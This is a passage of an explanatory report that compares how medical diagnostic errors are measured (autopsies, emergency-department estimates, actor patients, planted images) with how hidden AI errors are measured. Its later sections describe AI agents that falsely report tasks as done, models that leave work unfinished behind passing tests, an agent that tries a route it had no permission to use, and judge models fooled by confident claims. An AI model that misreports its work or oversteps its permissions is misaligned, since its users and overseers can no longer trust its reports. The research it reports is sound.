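| Lowest plausible harm rate for stroke | about 739,000 |
| Lowest plausible harm rate for pneumonia | about 727,000 |
| Lowest plausible harm rate for sepsis | about 722,000 |
| Lowest plausible harm rate for other infections | about 716,000 |
| Only the first-listed diagnosis | 549,000 |
| All four lowest harm rates together | about 517,000 |

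The total thus stays above half a million under fairly pessimistic assumptions about the inputs, but its meaning is less certain. The team counted patients who had a missed or delayed diagnosis and then died or became disabled from the disease. Some of them would have had the same outcome with a prompt diagnosis, as with Class II errors at autopsy. Newman-Toker and colleagues say the number of preventable cases is uncertain, yet their conclusion describes people who die or are disabled "by diagnostic error", when "after a diagnostic error" would fit the calculation better.

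Claims also affect the total less than this history suggests. Newman-Toker explains that the team constrained the calculation so that the severity weights from claims could change the ranking of diseases but not the total.

The supplement also compares the result with autopsy studies. The 371,000 deaths would be 14.1% of all US deaths in 2014, well above the 8.4% of hospital deaths in which Shojania's team expected a major error. Newman-Toker argues that a higher figure is plausible because most people die outside hospital, and because autopsy studies compare their findings only with the diagnosis at the time of death. Suppose a doctor mistakes a patient's bleeding aneurysm for a migraine and sends the patient home. The patient returns in a coma a week later, receives the correct diagnosis and dies. An autopsy would confirm that diagnosis, so the study would count no error.

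### The dispute over emergency departments

A few months before the national estimate appeared, many of the same researchers were already in a public argument about another one. Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, reviewed 279 studies for AHRQ. This is the report that put missed strokes among dizzy patients at up to 40%. AHRQ's *Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (2022), the published summary, applied the review's overall rates to 130 million emergency visits a year:

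| Outcome | Share of visits | People per year | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic error | 5.7% | 7.4 million | 5.1 to 10.2 million |
| Harm from an error | 2.0% | 2.6 million | 1.1 to 5.2 million |
| Death or serious permanent disability | 0.3% | 371,000 | 142,000 to 909,000 |

The last row includes about 250,000 deaths. (The national estimate also contains the number 371,000, but there it refers to deaths alone.)

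According to the review's abstract, these overall rates came from three of the 279 studies, conducted in Canada, Spain and Switzerland with a total of 1,758 patients. The death rate attracted the most criticism. Freeman, in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, describes an objection from Kristen Panthagani, a resident physician at Yale. The Canadian study followed 503 patients, one of whom died unexpectedly after a delayed diagnosis. One death in 503 is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 130 million visits is about 260,000.

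One death is too few to support a national estimate. The 95% confidence interval for one in 503 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or roughly 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year.

The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) had asked AHRQ not to publish the findings. In the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), ACEP and eight other organisations pointed out that the Canadian patients came from an area for the most seriously ill and so were not typical of emergency patients. They also objected that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and Switzerland still had none. The Swiss study had compared the emergency diagnosis with the final hospital diagnosis without assessing whether the correct diagnosis was already apparent on arrival. Its 12.3% is therefore a discrepancy rate, as the study itself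 had described it.

ACEP's criticism of the definition of error is more debatable. In its letter, ACEP argues that emergency physicians stabilise patients and rule out immediate dangers, and that their diagnoses are often provisional. This is a good reason not to count a diagnosis of "chest pain" as an error when a specialist later finds a harmless cause, but a much weaker one when a patient is sent home with an undiagnosed stroke, because ruling out strokes is part of the job ACEP describes.

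The letter also asked AHRQ to remove the malpractice data, which the review had used to attribute about 90% of errors to failures of judgement. ACEP argued that claims target individuals even when the causes lie in the system. That is a good reason for caution in using claims to divide blame between doctors and hospitals, but the files can still help show how a particular diagnosis went wrong.

Another critic, Dr Bivens, calculated that the review's death rate would mean 50 deaths a year in a department with 25,000 visits, which he considered too high (Becker's Hospital Review, *Physician accuses AHRQ of deeply flawed analysis in patient safety research*). The number does seem high, but emergency physicians would never hear of many of these deaths, so their impressions are poor evidence against it.

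The review team defended the death rate in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Freeman quotes. They said they had checked the rate against other sources before extrapolating, and that two independent studies supported a rate of 0.2–0.3%. They added that, at the review's rate, diagnostic error would cause 6.7% of deaths associated with emergency visits, within the 5.2–13% range from autopsy research. Panthagani replied that she had already addressed the other studies. The autopsy comparison is weaker than it appears because the 5.2–13% range includes Class II errors, which did not affect survival.

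In a separate statement to emergency physicians, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) were more conciliatory. They acknowledged that the evidence was imperfect and needed confirmation, and said that error rates in emergency departments were similar to those elsewhere in medicine. They called an error rate of just 5.7% a testament to emergency physicians' skill.

Jesse Pines, an emergency physician, reviewed a draft of the report for AHRQ. In *The AHRQ Diagnostic Errors Study* (Pines, 2022), he recalls telling the authors that the national estimates had "a fatal flaw and should be removed". He still found the lists of commonly missed diseases and atypical symptoms useful, and recommended SPADE for tracking errors. He seems right to separate the two, since the evidence on particular diseases comes from much larger studies than the overall rates do.

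The 2023 estimate of 795,000 adds up harms from individual diseases, so it does not depend directly on the Canadian death. But about 84% of the total in one of its main cross-checks depends on the disputed emergency review, which makes that check less independent than it looks. In the cross-check, Newman-Toker adds up serious harms by place of care and gets about 855,000. Of these, 430,000 come from the review's rate of serious harm. Another 291,000 come from primary and specialist clinics, whose rates the supplement derives by scaling down that same rate.

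## Test cases with known answers

All the methods described so far start with a real patient, and the pathologist, second reader or reviewer who later works out what was wrong can also make mistakes. Researchers avoid this problem by creating the case themselves. When they train a healthy man to complain of crushing chest pain, they know before he enters the clinic what the doctor should suspect. Someone who watches a real consultation sees what the doctor recommends but can't know what the patient has, as Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) point out in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*. Researchers can also present the same case to many doctors, which removes the differences between patients that make hospitals hard to compare.

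The planted case can be an actor, a written description or an image.

### Actors as patients

A standardized patient is a trained actor who presents a scripted illness, often without the doctor knowing that the patient is an actor. Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) used standardized patients in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* to look for contextual errors, which are treatment plans that ignore important circumstances in the patient's life. The actors made 399 visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee over two years, according to a news report by Moyer (2010).

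Weiner describes one of the scripts in *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, a podcast from the University of Illinois at Chicago. A man with poorly controlled asthma says that life has been tough since he lost his job. In the simple version, a doctor who asks about this learns that his wife's insurance covers him, so a higher dose is the right plan. In the other version, he can no longer afford his medicine and takes it only every other day, so he needs a cheaper drug. A doctor who doesn't ask will probably raise the dose in both versions, and the charts will look equally sound.

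The internists produced an error-free plan in 73% of the simple visits. The share fell to 38% when the script contained a hidden medical complication, 22% when the complication lay in the patient's circumstances, and 9% when the script contained both. Doctors who spent more time with the patient did no better on the cases that depended on circumstances. Not every contextual error is a diagnostic error, but the error in the asthma case is close to one because the doctor has misjudged why the treatment is failing.

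Every complicated visit gave the doctor an opportunity to make the error, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary practice. Suppose 5% of asthma patients can't afford their medicine and doctors choose the wrong plan for 78% of them. Errors of this kind would then occur in about 4% of asthma visits. The 5% is invented, and researchers would have to get the real figure from real patients.

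Actors can also reveal errors in the chart. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites research in which nearly a third of the physical examination steps doctors recorded had not taken place.

### What doctors know and what they do

Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015), in *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, sent 17 actors on 250 visits to 100 health-care providers in Delhi. Twenty-nine of the providers had a standard medical degree, and the others practised alternative medicine or had little or no formal training. The providers managed the case correctly in 21% of visits and recognised that the patient was an actor in about 5%.

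The team also tested the providers' knowledge with a vignette, a described case that each provider worked through with an interviewer. Pai (2015), a member of the team, reports that 50 of 69 providers ordered a chest X-ray or sputum test in the vignette, but only seven had ordered one for the actor. Researchers call this difference the know-do gap.

The table adds results from *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* and *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*. For the latter, Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015) studied 340 practitioners in the Indian state of Bihar, where the actor played the father of a two-year-old who was sick at home.

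| Place and measure | Vignette | Actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delhi, right test for suspected tuberculosis | 50 of 69 | 7 of 69 |
| Rural China, suspected tuberculosis managed correctly | 81% | 36% |
| Bihar, potentially harmful drugs for diarrhoea | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Bihar, correct treatment for diarrhoea | 3.5% | 0% |
| Bihar, correct treatment for pneumonia | 8.8% | 13.0% |

Pneumonia is the exception. Practitioners did slightly better with the actor than in the vignette, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Few of them knew the correct treatment, so few could have known it and failed to give it.

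*The Market for Healthcare in Low Income Countries* (Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) combined more than 5,000 actor visits from India, China and Kenya. Where both measures were available, providers managed cases correctly 20 to 80 percentage points more often in vignettes than with actors. The gap tended to be larger for trained than untrained providers. But vignettes are a noisy measure of knowledge. When interviewers repeated them with the same providers several months later, the two sets of results correlated at only about 0.3. Even after allowing for this noise, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at most 42% of what providers know reaches their patients.

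One explanation is that people try harder when they know they are being tested. Another is that a patient in a vignette pays nothing and never refuses a test. Banerjee and colleagues think many doctors avoid ordering expensive tests because distrustful patients would see the tests as a way to make money. They quote a gynaecologist in Patna who said that patients sent straight for costly tests would "run away and not come back".

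Doctors' own income also affects what they prescribe. Kwan and colleagues describe an experiment in Beijing in which actors posed as patients with a viral throat infection, which antibiotics don't help. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits when they could profit from the sale, but in only 14% when the actor planned to buy the medicine elsewhere. Lack of time is a less likely cause of the know-do gap, because providers in two of the Indian samples spent an average of only 15 to 30 minutes a day with patients.

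An earlier Delhi study also suggests that test awareness isn't the whole explanation. In *Money for nothing*, Das and Hammer gave doctors vignettes and observed them at work a month later. The doctors did less than they knew they should, even with an observer present.

### Confidence on written cases

Written cases let researchers compare a doctor's confidence with a known answer. In an experiment published in 2013, 118 US general internists diagnosed four cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in stages, from the history to definitive test results, and rated their confidence along the way.

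Doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so a doctor who was confidently wrong was less likely to order the test that would have shown the error.

Other studies found something similar. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both for the 60 cases they solved and for the 51 they got wrong. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, accuracy on seven cases was between 35% and 70%, and the case that participants most often got wrong was not the one they felt least sure about.

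Confidence is sometimes informative. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* found a clear association between confidence and accuracy in a study of suspicious spots on the face. In the hardest of its three tests, clinicians were right 48.7% of the time overall and 52.8% of the time when they felt confident, so even when confident they were wrong almost half the time.

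These results look worse than those from Leiden, where doctors' certainty before an autopsy was a fairly good guide to their errors. The choice of cases may explain much of the difference. Researchers who write test cases often include misleading ones, while most hospital patients are more typical. In a hospital, doctors' confidence can therefore separate the plainly puzzling patients from the rest without revealing the ones whose symptoms point to the wrong disease.

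### Planted images and test sets

For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. In the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

The gorilla experiment gives little information about how often radiologists miss disease, because they don't need to find gorillas in their work. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment with a more realistic target. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. The mass was outside the chest wall, where radiologists don't look for lung nodules. Thirty-three radiologists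 didn't report the mass, and 15 didn't report the lymph nodes.

Both experiments depend on surprise, so they work only once per reader. A radiologist who has seen one gorilla may look for others. Hults and colleagues criticise several studies for planting more than one unexpected object without reporting how many people noticed the first.

Test sets measure how well readers find the diseases they are supposed to find. Everyone who reads mammograms for the British screening programme must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues a set of 60 cases twice a year. Each set typically mixes difficult cancers with normal and benign cases (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*).

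Test sets need the extra cancers because 60 ordinary mammograms would usually contain one cancer or none. In high-income countries, screening finds only about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Look how far we have come*. Judging a reader by real results can take years, but a test set can reveal clear differences between readers far sooner. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016), 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in one test set, and 726 experienced readers detected 86%.

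*The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) cites a regional study that found a strong correlation between test scores and real-life performance for cancer detection. The 2023 paper also says that PERFORMS accurately reflects real-life reading. But a correlation shows only that readers who do better on the test also tend to do better in the clinic, and all of them could still miss more cancers in the clinic than on the test.

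### Knowing what to look for

People taking a test often know what to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists who had been told to search for that type of lesion failed to find any in an average of only 4.5 patients.

Such instructions don't always matter. In another experiment, 37 doctors examined abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but detected about as many abnormalities in the other one. The hint may have made so little difference because radiologists routinely look for unexpected findings.

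Doctors can even perform worse when they know they are being tested. David Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already interpreted in the clinic, mixed with others. The radiologists had performed better in the clinic. They may have been less careful with the second reading because no patient's care depended on it. A test score can therefore be too high or too low, and researchers can't correct it without knowing which.

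### Rare targets

People also tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when they know what to look for. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. They knew in both conditions that they were in an experiment, so knowing this can't explain the difference.

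Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, they missed 12%. The second reading was also obviously a test, so rarity may not account for the whole difference. Either way, the second reading alone would have greatly understated how many cancers the radiologists missed in practice.

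In an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003), fourteen readers looked for abnormalities on chest images, and their accuracy did not change significantly whether an abnormality appeared in 2% of the images or in 28%. But the study's accuracy measure captured how well readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones, regardless of how readily they called an image abnormal. If rarity mainly makes readers more reluctant to report a finding, they will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms, and this measure may hardly change. Also, 2% is higher than the rate of cancer in most screening.

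The best protection against both problems is to mix planted cases into ordinary work a few at a time, as Evans did. Sending unannounced actors to a clinic as patients does much the same.

### What planted cases can't test

Actors can present only some diseases. Kwan and colleagues exclude conditions with visible physical signs, such as injuries and pregnancy. An actor could tell the story of the man with supposed renal colic, but an ultrasound would show a healthy abdomen. The tuberculosis studies avoided this problem because researchers judged whether the provider ordered the right test, not what the test found. Kwan and colleagues also note that nobody has validated the method for repeated visits to the same doctor.

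A single visit can also make providers look worse than they are. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that some providers may prescribe a first treatment and expect the patient to return if it fails. In their Indian samples, 61% of visits ended without a stated diagnosis, so researchers had to judge the treatment instead. Actors also describe their symptoms clearly, while real patients often give a confused account that can mislead the doctor.

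Planted cases reveal only the kinds of error that their designers thought of. Because the script included a lost job, Weiner's team could find doctors who ignored it. Test sets made from real scans contain more variety, but they can include only cancers that somebody eventually found.

Most of the cost of an actor study is in developing the scripts and training the actors. After that, Kwan and colleagues say, a large study costs about as much as other ways of observing care, or less. But the visits also use clinic time. *CMC letter to Clancy re Patient Experience Study* (2015) conveys a committee's complaint that actors in Weiner's research had taken real appointments from US veterans and tied up laboratory tests. The burden was small in the 2010 study, with fewer than four visits per doctor over two years, but unlike the doctors, the patients waiting for appointments had not agreed to take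 part.

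## Evidence that AI errors pass as successes

Many tests of AI systems work much like a standardized patient's visit. In the benchmark tau2-bench, a program simulates a customer who wants to change a flight or get a refund, and an AI agent (a model that can use software as well as write text) has to help. The designers know in advance what the company's database should contain at the end, so they can compare that with what the agent tells the customer.

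A false success is a task that an AI reports, or a grader accepts, as completed when the AI did not complete it correctly. If the AI instead crashes, refuses or says it could not finish, the failure is visible and somebody can step in. *HINTBench* (2026) gives an example of a false success. A user asks an assistant to move a team meeting back by 30 minutes, add the new project lead, write an agenda and email it to everyone. The assistant does the first three, but then the mail server times out and the system returns "failed". The assistant still tells the user that the email "has been sent successfully to all participants", so the user has no reason to send it again.

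The benchmark's designers planted that false report, but AI agents also produce such reports on their own. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) quotes an airline agent that told a customer the reservation had been updated and a $686 refund processed to the card, though the database had no record of it.

### Counting false successes

Advani collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,730 of them, the database ended in the wrong state. A program searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases indicating success, such as "has been processed", and phrases indicating failure, such as "I cannot". It labelled 616 runs as false successes and 753 as honest failures. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

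| Type of customer service | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% |

To check the labels, a person classified 200 of the failed runs before seeing the program's answers. The person and the program agreed on 91.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.86. That is much closer agreement than most reviewers of medical records reach, but the sample left out the runs that the program had classified as ambiguous. The check also compared one person with a list of phrases, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree.

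The labels also mark a false success whenever a run fails and ends with a confident message, without checking whether the claim in that message is true. An agent that truthfully says "your return has been submitted" but forgets the customer's second request could count as a false success. The customer is still misled about whether the job is finished, but not every one of the 616 agents invented an action.

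Figures given as shares of failures are also a poor guide to how far to trust an agent that reports success. In the airline and retail tests, 4,538 runs succeeded and about 601 were false successes. If the agents reported all their real successes, about 12% of their success reports were false.

The telecom result may be the most useful, and there most failures did not pass as successes. The simulated customer in those tests could also act on the system and see whether the problem was solved, much as a patient notices that the pain has not gone away. But the customer's ability to check may not explain the result, because telecom was the only domain that allowed it, and its tasks differed in other ways.

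The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found that the model tended to infer that the action had worked, without checking the database.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of interpreting phrases. Its agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, then record either "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani used only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail", since the other two recorded "success" whenever they finished. Even so, these agents marked 1,425 of their 1,879 failures with a recorded status (75.8%) as successes. They recorded "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are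 all old models.

Newer models succeed far more often, but they still falsely claim success. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models controlled a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. A program checked each result, and the model did not see the outcome. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts and falsely claimed success in three of the other 20 (15.0%). Claude Opus 5, tested in two software set-ups, falsely claimed success in 13 of 38 failures (34.2%) in one and 11 of 41 (26.8%) in the other. If the models also claimed all their real successes, about one in 20 of GPT-6 Astra's success claims was false, compared with about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's. The counts are small, and robot tasks depend on judging positions from camera images, so these rates may not apply to office work.

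### Why judge models missed them

Companies that run agents often can't check every claim against a known answer. A common substitute is a judge model, an AI model that reads the record of a run and labels it a success or failure. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge produced a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating, which together gave a suspicion score.

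The measure of accuracy is called AUROC. Take one false success and one real success at random. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives the false one the higher suspicion score. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.5 and 0.2. That makes four pairs, and the false success has the higher score in three of them:

AUROC = 3 / 4 = 0.75

A perfect judge would score 1, and a guessing judge would score 0.5. The best result on tau2-bench was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. No judge scored above 0.64 when given a checklist or asked to go through the run step by step. Three judges were also shown the full task specification, which the agents had never seen, and none of them scored above 0.64 either.

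Advani concludes that the judges took confident closing messages as evidence of completion. They gave runs that ended with a claim of success much lower suspicion scores than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of whether the runs had succeeded. In a small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of honest failures to claim success confidently, while the rest of the record stayed the same. The new wording misled GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, into changing their verdicts in 11 of 45 cases each. Wording can't fully explain the judges' errors, because removing the last message altogether improved four of the five judges only slightly and made the fifth a little worse.

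On AppWorld the best judge scored only 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges treating long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of finished work. The judges also had very little evidence, because they received the agent's requests to the apps (such as "get the shopping cart") but not the apps' replies.

A more basic problem is that the AppWorld sample contained no completed tasks, only 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The judges had to say whether the agent had succeeded, and the right answer was always "no". A judge that recognised every failure with equal confidence would score 0.5, the same as one that guessed. The AppWorld result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether judges can detect failed work, and the tau2-bench result is better evidence.

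Advani also trained simple programs to detect false successes from the words in the record. On tau2-bench tasks outside its training data, one of these programs reached an AUROC of 0.83, clearly better than the judges. Its accuracy fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

The study's most striking comparison is less fair because, as with autopsy rates, its two percentages have different denominators. The study reports that when each method flags 10% of the runs for human review, the program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the program assessed and about 45% of those the judge assessed. If 45 of 100 runs were false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged ten runs could find only 22% of them.

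All five judges are older models, and newer ones may do better. But the study shows that a judge can read the whole conversation and still miss the error, just as two reviewers could have agreed that the renal colic diagnosis was sound.

### What automated checks leave out

A false success can also get past a check that doesn't rely on the agent's claims. Automated tests run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one, and many AI benchmarks count a task as solved if the code passes. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with human review. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and considered none of the 15 ready to use.

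The problems in those four submissions were mostly unfinished work, such as missing documentation or too few new tests. The main function was missing or incorrect in only one of them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed. The code was therefore useful, though less finished than the test result suggested.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study that resembles a blind second reading. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written and 47 human-written changes to three projects without being told which were which. Of the AI-written changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The projects had accepted all 47 human-written changes years before, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

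METR used the 68% as a baseline. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, METR reported 34 / 68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. METR's correction for strict reviewers improves on many of the radiology studies, which counted every disagreement as the first reader's error.

The maintainers' reasons for rejection included untidy code, changes that broke other parts of the program, and changes that did not fix the reported problem. Only the last two reasons clearly indicate false successes. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 50% figure should not be applied to current models.

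OpenAI warns that tests can also reject valid solutions when they are written too strictly around one particular change. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 reported problems, and found a valid solution to only one of those problems. In that study, at least, the tests wrongly passed far more changes than they wrongly failed.

An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench had scored as successful. They found broken company rules, invented policies or claims about actions the agent had not taken in 27–78% of these runs, depending on the model and the type of customer service. As with the patient whose pneumonia gets better on an antibiotic meant for bronchitis, the outcome is good, so nobody checks how it came about.

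The range is uncertain because GPT-5 graded the three models and was one of them. In Advani's study, GPT-5 agreed with a human about false successes 83.5% of the time, which is decent, but many violations could still be mistaken. Cao and colleagues also read 131 of the cases themselves and found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring and accidental successes.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

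Current models are very capable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions machine-checked mathematical work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The paper examines how reliably the same generation of models handles simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and asked 18 models each question six times. They then calculated how often a model would answer correctly on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if asked each question in a group four times.

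| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some fall is inevitable, because each of the 16 answers could be wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. In four tries at the same question, it was right every time on 97.5% of questions, wrong every time on about 2.1%, and inconsistent on only about 0.4%.

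Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again would expose few of its errors, because the second answer would nearly always match the first, whether the first was right or wrong. Repeating questions reveals more about less consistent models. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

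Most wrong answers also came without a warning. A judge model found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failed responses from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge found fewer but ranked the companies in the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often correct answers were hedged, so their results don't show whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong. Many wrong answers were also hard to spot, with 40% either off by one or wrong in a single element.

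The exam is good evidence that the best current models still make confident, plausible errors, but it gives little idea of how common those errors are in everyday use. Like the misleading cases in tests of doctors' confidence, its questions were chosen because they cause trouble, and at least one model had failed each of them during development. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions (one per group), a lower share than any of the four models in the table achieved over the whole test.

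### One practitioner's experience

The hardest tasks often have no known answer, which makes them difficult to study in a benchmark. In April 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher's account of using models for such work. It describes one person's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and contains no systematic count.

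The author reports that the models often skipped the difficult parts of a large task, said they had finished, and mentioned the gaps vaguely or not at all. The author once asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. When the author asked directly whether it had restructured the program, the model said no.

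Like the painkiller in the renal colic case, the passing tests seemed to confirm the result, but they would have passed even if the work had not been done.

The author also had other AI models review the work. This helped, but the reviewers sometimes accepted the first model's flattering description of its own work, especially if nobody had told them what kind of cheating to look for. Radiologists who see the first report before they read a scan have a similar problem.

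One would expect the most trouble on long, unsupervised tasks at the limit of a model's ability, and the author says that ordinary programming with close supervision probably causes much less. Like an autopsy series of puzzling deaths, the account shows what can go wrong and how the errors stay hidden, but not how often they occur. The author thought it about 70% likely that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

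### Training that rewards looking right

Even if a model's errors were unrelated to how its work is checked, some would pass by chance. Training can make such errors more common. Developers train a model by scoring its attempts at many tasks and adjusting it to produce more of whatever scored well. The score comes from a person, a judge model or an automated test, and each sometimes gives bad work a high score.

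In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 tasks and gets 70 right. The grader approves those 70 answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so 12.5% of the approved answers are wrong. After training, the model gets 75 right, and its other 25 answers look good enough that the grader approves all 100. The model is more accurate and its score has risen from 80 to 100, but the share of approved answers that are wrong has doubled to 25%.

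In an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback and then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often than before.

Later evidence is more indirect. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. Both agents first tried a route they had no permission to use, and the system refused. One agent apologised. The other said it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". Both later got permission and delivered the clips, and both received the full reward because the automated check tested only where the clips ended up.

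That check neither rewarded nor penalized the false claim. If the second agent had stopped after its false report, the check would have caught it. A grader that read only the report might have missed it, and training with that grader would then have rewarded the lie.

The Redwood Research author believes that poor scoring of hard-to-check tasks is the main cause of the overstated work. This is plausible, but the author inferred it from how the models behave and did not test different ways of training them. The large differences between models in Advani's study fit this explanation, because all eight faced the same kinds of task, but other differences between the models could also have caused them.

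Doctors respond to incentives, as the Beijing doctors did when they could profit from antibiotics, but nobody trains them by comparing thousands of diagnoses with autopsy findings and reinforcing whatever the pathologist missed. There is therefore little reason for their mistakes to become harder for pathologists to see. When autopsies in Zurich revealed fewer major errors over the years, better diagnosis was a reasonable explanation. But when a check that was also used to train an AI model finds fewer errors, the model may have become more accurate, or it may have learned which errors the check misses.

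## Carrying over sampling, second review and record review to AI work

A company can avoid this ambiguity by keeping some of its checks out of training. Autopsies, second readings and record review are useful patterns for these checks because they examine the work instead of waiting for something to go wrong. The closest AI equivalents are a complete check of a random sample of accepted outputs, an independent review by people or other models, and a structured reading of the agent's logs of its actions and the replies it received.

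### Auditing a random sample

Most failures on simple questions look like finished answers. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 answered wrongly in 5.85% of attempts and failed visibly, by refusing or running out of space, in 0.76%. Reviewers can count the wrong answers only by checking outputs that no one has questioned.

The autopsy studies suggest a way to estimate how many accepted AI outputs are wrong. Researchers already use parts of the method proposed here. Each month, a company would draw a random sample from all the outputs it accepted, and auditors would check every part of each one against the best available evidence. If they found errors in 20 of 400 outputs, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If the company had accepted 10,000 outputs that month, probably between 330 and 760 of them would be wrong.

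Finding no errors is less reassuring than it sounds. If 1% of outputs were wrong, an audit of 300 would still find none about one time in 20:

0.99^300 = 0.049

No errors in 300 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, or 100 wrong outputs in 10,000.

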